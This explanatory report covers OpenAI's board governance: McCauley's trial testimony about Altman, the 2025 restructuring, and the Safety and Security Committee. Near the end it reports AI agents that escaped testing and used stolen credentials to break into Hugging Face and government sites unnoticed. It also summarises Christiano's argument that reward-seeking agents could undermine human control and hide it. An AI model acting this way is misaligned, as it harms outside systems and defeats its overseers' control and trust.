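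McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Bret Taylor as a director months before the dismissal, and that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial towards Altman. She thought, but was not certain, that Taylor had brought up his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. The departing directors therefore accepted a chair whom at least one of them had reason to think was too close to Altman. They may have had little choice by then, but McCauley's doubts make it harder to defend choosing Taylor to oversee the investigation.

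McCauley's most specific evidence was her confirmation of six incidents that contributed to the dismissal:

| Incident | What Altman allegedly did |
|---|---|
| AI safety expert | Delayed the appointment of one to the board |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Said that the safety board had approved all three of them |
| GPT-4 test in India | Did not disclose that it went ahead without the joint safety board's review |
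| ChatGPT | Did not tell the board before the launch |
| Toner's seat | Falsely said that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Falsely said that the legal department had told him it needed no safety board review |

The lawyer supplied the descriptions in this list, and McCauley mostly answered "yes" to them. Her evidence is stronger for some items than for others. She knew first-hand what she had said about Toner and what the board had heard about ChatGPT. For GPT-4 Turbo she relied on screenshots, and Sutskever had not checked that allegation either.

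McCauley also supplied the phrase that attracted the most attention when she testified that Altman's deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", as Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. She said the board was hearing about a culture in which other people copied his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), which suggests that she was at least partly passing on what senior staff had told the directors.

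### Safety and trust

Four of McCauley's six incidents involve safety reviews or safety expertise. This seems hard to reconcile with Toner's statement in December 2023 that the dismissal was not about AI safety, or with WilmerHale's finding that it did not arise from concerns about product safety.

The accounts are compatible, because directors can distrust what they hear about a product's safety without thinking the product is dangerous. McCauley complained that Altman had left the directors uninformed or misinformed about the reviews. She did not allege that the test in India harmed anyone or that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Schizer likewise testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was required, a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe.

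Accurate reporting to the board matters more in AI than in many industries. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Part-time directors cannot inspect a model and judge its safety themselves, so they have to rely on being told accurately which checks the company has done. The chief executive was the OpenAI directors' main source of information.

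But safety was still part of the reason the directors cared. McCauley testified that doubts about the nonprofit's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner's December denial, which Robison paraphrased, is therefore accurate if it means that no particular danger prompted the dismissal, but not if it means that safety played no part.

Toner's resignation statement is more consistent with the later allegations. She wrote that the issue was supervision, and nearly all of the allegations concern something that made supervision harder. In these accounts, neither woman gives a wish to slow down OpenAI's work as a motive. Toner wished the new board "all the best" in November and criticised it in May, but Altman had rejoined it in between.

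### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. According to KTVU, he said "I was not trying to deceive the Board" and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". When Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked about McCauley's accusation of a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he was "not aware of it in those words". He acknowledged a breakdown of trust with the board and "a big difference of opinion".

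Under cross-examination, Altman would not concede that the directors had dismissed him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the old board's departure had been one of his conditions for returning. He had wanted a new board that was stable and "would work with me". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he also criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

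These answers are mostly about Altman's intentions. The directors may not have heard about ChatGPT or the startup fund when they should have, even if he never meant to deceive them. That explanation works less well for the allegation about Toner's seat. If he told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, and McCauley had said nothing of the kind, it would take a fairly large misunderstanding to explain it.

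The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May in less than two hours, and the judge dismissed his claims because of it. Musk said he would appeal. His claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Toner and McCauley were witnesses, not parties. Even if he had sued in time, the jury could have reached a verdict on what happened to his donations without deciding whether to believe Altman or the two former directors.

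## Safety oversight under the boards that followed

Toner and McCauley's main complaint was that they could not supervise OpenAI properly. Their successors must supervise a much larger company with more capable models. To oversee safety, a board needs the legal power to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, enough independence to use that power, some expertise in AI safety, and accurate information. By late 2026 the board's written powers over releases were more detailed than in 2023, but there was no publicly confirmed case of the board using them.

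### The Safety and Security Committee

In the last week of May 2024, as Toner and McCauley were publishing their criticisms, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safety work, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which he also sat. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) questioned how open he would be about any problems the committee found.

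Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

The committee became independent of management in September 2024. Altman and Taylor left it, Kolter took over as chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. According to OpenAI, company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The full board, which still included Altman, shared this oversight of launches.

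It is unclear whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News, described the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. If that is right, the committee allowed Astra's release.

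The most likely use of the power came later that month. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models.

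The committee exists to make decisions like this delay, but OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns, and Beaumont does not mention the committee. It may have ordered the delay, approved it or only heard about it. A committee can also be effective without ever using its veto, if managers hold back models they expect it to reject. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a committee from one that never objects.

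### The October 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight after she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, intervened.

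Under the restructuring announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake at closing as 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% belonged to current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

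The cap on investors' returns is gone, and the Foundation now gains in proportion to its holding. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presented this as "a direct path to major resources" for the nonprofit. But it also gives the Foundation a large financial interest in a company whose products it may have to stop.

The Foundation controls Group, regardless of the size of its stake, through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint Group's directors. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum signed with OpenAI. The Foundation can also remove directors, but other shareholders may have some say in removals because neither state's document describes that power as exclusive. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell most of its assets.

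The Foundation's board is free to give up the Class N shares, but it would lose its control by doing so. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is long enough for the attorney general to go to court.

The two states also secured several conditions on safety:

- On safety and security issues, Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
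- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the Foundation and Group gives the committee an effective right of approval over Group's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of Group, but can attend all of its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
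- OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Most of these conditions preserved existing powers. According to the California Attorney General, the committee already had authority to halt a release, and its right of approval was "consistent with current practice". The prior board also owed its duty to the mission, not to investors.

More importantly, somebody outside OpenAI can now enforce the rules. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior managers at Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. This improves on the deal Toner and McCauley left with, which consisted of promises they had no votes to enforce. But enforcement still depends on the state finding out about a breach. The memorandum also does not define "safety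 and security issues", and many decisions, such as when to launch a model or how long to test it, are both commercial and safety decisions.

The board's power over the chief executive seems to have weakened. Neither state's document covers his dismissal, and Shopifreaks reported that the 2025 bylaws made dismissing him harder than it was under the old majority rule. The Foundation can still replace Group's directors, but it may not be able to remove him by a quick majority decision, as the board did in November 2023.

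Schizer, the governance expert paid by Musk's side, also objected to the financial terms. He testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. More broadly, he thought OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice in several key areas. He based these opinions on facts that Molo asked him to assume. He was testifying as an expert for the first time and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case, according to The Mendocino Voice.

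Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, cross-examined Schizer about his lack of expertise in AI and his inability to value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to know a nonprofit board's duties. Jackson then pointed out that the Foundation's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the Foundation could have had more money.

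Jackson's case was more persuasive on safety, because another $50 billion would not make the directors more willing to halt a release. The Delaware review, for which Jennings retained her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, also counts against Schizer's criticism of the 2025 terms. Schizer's argument that a board cannot excuse a skipped safety review is stronger, since it does not depend on a valuation.

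### Two boards with mostly the same members

Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after Congress released emails between him and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Only Taylor and D'Angelo remained from the initial board. OpenAI listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation in June 2026. The Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September. If nobody has left since June, the board has eleven members.

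| Director | Background | Votes on Group's board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | Yes |
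| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor | No | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No | Yes |

The committee places for D'Angelo and Seligman come from the September 2024 announcement, so they may be out of date.

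Measured by how many directors work at OpenAI, this board is more independent than the one that dismissed Altman. Three of the six directors worked there in 2023, and now only Altman does. But nine of the eleven also vote on the board of Group, the company the Foundation is supposed to control. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that if the Foundation ever wanted to overrule Group's board, most of its directors would have to overrule a board on which they also vote.

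Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, but it lasted less than five days. Molo made a similar argument at the trial. According to California Insider, he played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman appeared to acknowledge the former directors' complaint that he had de facto control of the board.

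California addressed the overlap between the two boards, though not very forcefully. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on their duties to each, taught by Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most of Group's directors must be independent, but Group's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

Both states also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director besides Kolter who was not on Group's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, satisfies Delaware's version. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states but did not claim that it met this requirement.

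### Expertise in AI safety

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the jury that she had worried in November 2023 because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The initial members of the new board, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, were not AI safety specialists, and neither were the directors who joined in March 2024. The board had no such specialist until Kolter joined that summer. Inside Philanthropy describes him as a specialist in AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems.

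OpenAI was also closing teams that worked on long-term risks. The Superalignment team studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, while AGI Readiness considered the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice, reporting Campbell's testimony, places the end of both teams in late 2024. That date fits AGI Readiness but is too late for Superalignment. Superalignment's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May, and by September The Decoder was reporting that OpenAI had already disbanded its alignment team.

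Leike complained on leaving that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Part of the dispute was about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment's work over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to that share. The team lasted less than one of the four years. OpenAI had not specified how much the team should receive in any one year, so it is hard to say exactly when the company broke its promise.

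According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell acknowledged under cross-examination that building artificial general intelligence probably required significant funding. She also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The second concession hurts Musk's credibility as a critic more than it weakens her criticism, since OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still have become less safe than it used to be.

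OpenAI continued some safety work after it closed the teams. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness in February 2026, and in September it cited its safety researchers' concerns when it delayed a model. Still, directors depend on staff who look for problems, and OpenAI had broken up two groups that did this.

Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the board's own expertise has grown. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. The prior board had considered him, among other researchers, during its stalled search for a safety expert. The committee now has two directors who are technical specialists in AI safety, up from one, Kolter. OpenAI had also listed some of its technical experts on the committee in 2024,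 but as employees they were not independent of management.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that these numbers expressed his subjective beliefs.

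He argued that AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. He also argued that companies were training their AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks.

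Christiano added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment proves little on its own. He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will recuse himself from everything there that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses an experienced evaluator, which may slightly weaken outside scrutiny.

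### Information and the incidents of 2026

In 2023 the directors complained that Altman withheld information from them, but the incidents of 2026 showed that OpenAI itself did not always know what its AI was doing.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. In September the company disclosed further cases, including agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation. Ammon News reported that agents had broken into outside systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September.

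The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in because the agents were still in testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so its authority covers the conditions under which the company tests them. The incidents show that the testing safeguards failed, but not whether the committee had reviewed them, or had asked for better ones and been ignored.

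Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that METR released a detailed report in late August. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate, but the directors would have had little chance of learning about misbehaviour that the company's own researchers missed.

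They have stronger rights to information than the prior board did. Kolter can attend every meeting of Group's board and its committees, which would make it harder for management to tell the two boards different things. Under California's terms, the Foundation can also call on Group's staff, research and models where it reasonably needs them. If Group disagrees about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. How useful these rights are depends partly on whether employees feel able to speak frankly.

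By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Chan reported that on 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

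The three gave their side in a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. The letter describes internal policies for the investigation as still "being developed in real time".
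- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

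These explanations are plausible, but they come from people defending their own conduct, and OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, especially if the rules are still changing. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be sensible whoever is right about the dismissals. They also asked it to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

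The three worried that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the directors would lose the kind of source that mattered most in 2023, when Toner and McCauley learned much of what they knew about Altman from Sutskever and Murati. Company leaders still brief the Safety and Security Committee on its most important decisions, so it needs other people who are willing to say when those briefings are wrong.
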